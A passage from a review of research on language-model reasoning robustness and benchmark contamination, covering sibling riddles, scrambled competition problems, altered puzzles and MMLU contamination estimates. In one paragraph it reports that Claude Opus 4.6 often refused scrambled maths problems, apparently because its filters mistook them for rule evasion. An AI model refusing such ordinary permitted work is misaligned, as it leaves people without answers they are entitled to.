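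All four models reached their collapse point when the problem included conflicting instructions, such as to disregard part of the task. This result is harder to interpret, because a user who adds an explicit instruction may well want the model to follow it. The models also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, which they usually solved as if the premise were possible. The best models in Yang and Wang's engineering test have since overcome this weakness, at least on five types of problem.

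### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, think that GSM-Symbolic gives no conclusive evidence that strong models such as GPT-4o break down on simple problems. Their test uses a much shorter question and produces much larger differences. The question is how many sisters Alice's brother has if she has four brothers and two sisters. The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, regardless of how many brothers she has.

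The researchers call this the Alice in Wonderland problem. They wrote four versions with different numbers, none greater than seven, and tested each model on every version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost never right on one version and almost always right on another. The pattern was similar whether they asked it to think carefully, asked for only the number, or gave neither instruction. GPT-4o averaged 59% across the four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and several never gave a right answer.

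These differences are too large to be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy were 50% on every version, its score over 60 attempts would usually fall between about 37% and 63%. But each set of 60 attempts measures accuracy on only one version. Four versions are enough to show that accuracy depends on the numbers in the problem, though far too few to show how often this happens across problems in general.

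To find out what the models were getting wrong, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N, the number given)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that failed on the original problem did well on all three control questions, and their results no longer varied widely from version to version. The last question is an especially good control because its answer is the same number as in the original problem. The models could therefore read the numbers, work out that Alice is a girl and do the addition. They failed when they had to work out the family relationships from her brother's position, and their success at this depended on numbers that should make no difference. The models thus failed an invariance test on a problem with hardly any room for arithmetic errors,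 which is better evidence of fragile reasoning than the average drop on GSM-Symbolic.

Publishing the problem may also have quickly spoiled it as a test. Nezhurina and colleagues made it public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved all four versions almost every time but did far worse on a similar problem with both Alice and Bob in it. The researchers suspect that the original problem was in its training data. To show that this could produce such results, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on versions of the original. It went from almost no right answers to nearly perfect scores on most versions but still did poorly on the problem with Alice and Bob. The similarity between the two models' results supports the researchers' suspicion, but a month left little time for the problem to enter Claude's training data, and Claude might have been better at the simpler problem for other reasons.

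The researchers tested reasoning models on newer variations, including one that replaces brothers and sisters with friends. The table compares the models' scores on these variations with their scores on AIME 2024, a demanding high-school mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
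| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |

R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B solved almost three quarters of the competition problems but almost none of the versions of a much easier problem. The near-zero score looks more like the result of one consistent misreading than of a general inability to reason, but a user couldn't have predicted it from the competition score. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across this problem and two harder ones, and their results varied only slightly between versions. The researchers can't rule out that these two models had seen similar problems, and they acknowledge that the problems they used lack diversity. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

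### Competition problems in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes only the text of problems, because changing the numbers can make the arithmetic harder. It alters the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. For example, it spells every word backwards, adds "not not" before numbers and adjectives, mixes two problems together word by word, or writes the text into a grid that has to be read up and down the columns. The prompt explains how to undo each change except "not not", which needs no decoding. The model then has to recover the problem and solve it.

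On the benchmark, released in April 2026, accuracy averaged over the 13 changes fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook scrambled text for an attempt to get around its rules. The refusals matter to anyone who needs an answer, but they don't show whether Claude could have solved the problems.

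In the open models, a drop in score could come from the decoding or from the mathematics. Qwen3 and another open model scored 0% on some of the changes that break words into separate characters. Decoding alone can be hard, as it was for GPT-4 with shift ciphers. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, was sensitive to the direction of the text. It solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. The researchers call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no human results.

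Length probably played a part too. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, and a model that uses thousands of tokens on decoding has fewer left for the problem. In a separate experiment with a higher limit, they put several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. While working on it, the models still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention in the middle and later layers to the earlier problems. A model's own earlier working can therefore be enough to lower its accuracy on an unaltered problem.

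The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are good evidence that they can answer problems that don't look familiar, but they don't show that the models worked out the answers afresh. Both exams were public before the models came out, and the published answers were still correct because the mathematics hadn't changed. A model that had memorised those answers could decode enough of the text to recognise a problem and then recall its answer. GSM-Symbolic rules this out by changing the numbers, though this sometimes changes the difficulty too.

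### Changing the rules of a puzzle

Changing a puzzle's rules makes a remembered solution useless, even if the rest of the puzzle is familiar. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 15 for four discs, and many textbooks and web pages explain it.

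*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten frontier models on the four-disc Tower of Hanoi, both in its standard form and with an added rule that the smallest disc may not move directly between pegs A and C. All ten solved both versions. The models were also given a sliding-block puzzle, in which a vehicle has to get out of a traffic jam, and an altered version in which one vehicle can move in only one direction. Seven solved the ordinary version and six the altered one, a difference too small to mean anything.

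These models are much more recent than those in the other tests, and include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A model that recited the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi would have broken the new rule, but it could have recalled that solution and repaired it in two places. When a four-disc tower goes from A to C, the smallest disc moves eight times in the standard solution, always from A to B, B to C or C to A. Only the two moves from C to A break the rule. If the disc goes through B each time instead, the solution takes two extra moves, for a total of 17, which is the length of the shortest solution that Shi and colleagues report for the altered puzzle.

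A model that notices which moves are now illegal and finds a detour is still using context, since its solution changed when a relevant rule did. But the puzzle was evidently too easy to distinguish between models. Even Step 5 Preview, which completed only 6.8% of the main benchmark's tasks, solved both versions. The researchers say their results fit planning better than recall but can't rule out memorisation. A stronger test would use five or six discs, or a rule that forces a different plan from the first move onward.

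### Estimating contamination

The case for memorisation would be stronger if researchers knew which problems a model had seen. With an open model, they can search its training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Developers of closed models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to use indirect methods. In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar tried three of these methods on MMLU and got very different figures (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*).

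They first took 513 questions, nine from every subject, searched the web for the first 150 characters of each, and collected short extracts from the top five results. They called a question contaminated if the extracts contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is six questions out of nine, so the true share could be from about 30% to over 90%.

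A question that appears on a website may or may not have been in a model's training data, and the search would also miss reworded copies. Reddy and Karmakar nevertheless estimate how much contamination raised scores:

estimated gain = accuracy × share of contaminated questions × 0.4

For science and technology subjects, this is 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or about 5.4 points. But the factor of 0.4 is fixed in advance, so the formula only rescales the contamination rate and doesn't measure any model's gain. Measuring that gain would require comparing the model's accuracy on contaminated and clean questions of similar difficulty.

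Next, they asked six models to fill in missing text. In one task they hid a wrong option, and in the other a long word in the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model supplied the exact word or at least half the words of the option. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this standard, which they compare with a rate close to zero for random guessing. But language models learn to predict missing words from their surroundings, and even someone who had never seen an exam could often fill in a blank in one of its questions. A fairer baseline would be the success rate on newly written questions of the same kind. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 72.5% comes from memory.

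One result suggests a problem with the scoring. DeepSeek-R1 never supplied an exact word or option, but it matched at least half the words of the hidden option 76.6% of the time, far more often than any other model. The researchers call this a sign of "distributed memorization". Their program may instead have read R1's long written reasoning rather than its final answer, since a long text will contain half the words of many options without matching any of them exactly. The same fault would explain why R1 scored only 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions in their next experiment, barely better than guessing.

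In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and also wrote a version of each that described people, places and things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The researchers take the 7.0-point drop from the originals to the indirect versions as evidence that the models rely on familiar wording, but their results by subject, which should come from the same answers, imply a drop of 11.5 points. Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o's score did not fall on them and rose 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written.

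The indirect versions are also harder, because a reader must first work out who or what the question is about. A model that had never seen the originals might therefore also do worse on the indirect versions. The paraphrases avoid this problem if they keep the meaning, but the paper doesn't describe any check that they do.

Reddy and Karmakar argue that the methods support each other because the largest drops were in law and ethics, which they describe as heavily contaminated. Their evidence of contamination comes mostly from other subjects, such as accounting and philosophy. If memory of the wording caused the drops, they should be larger on the questions the web search flagged than on the rest. The researchers couldn't check this because they had deliberately excluded the searched questions from the rewording experiment.
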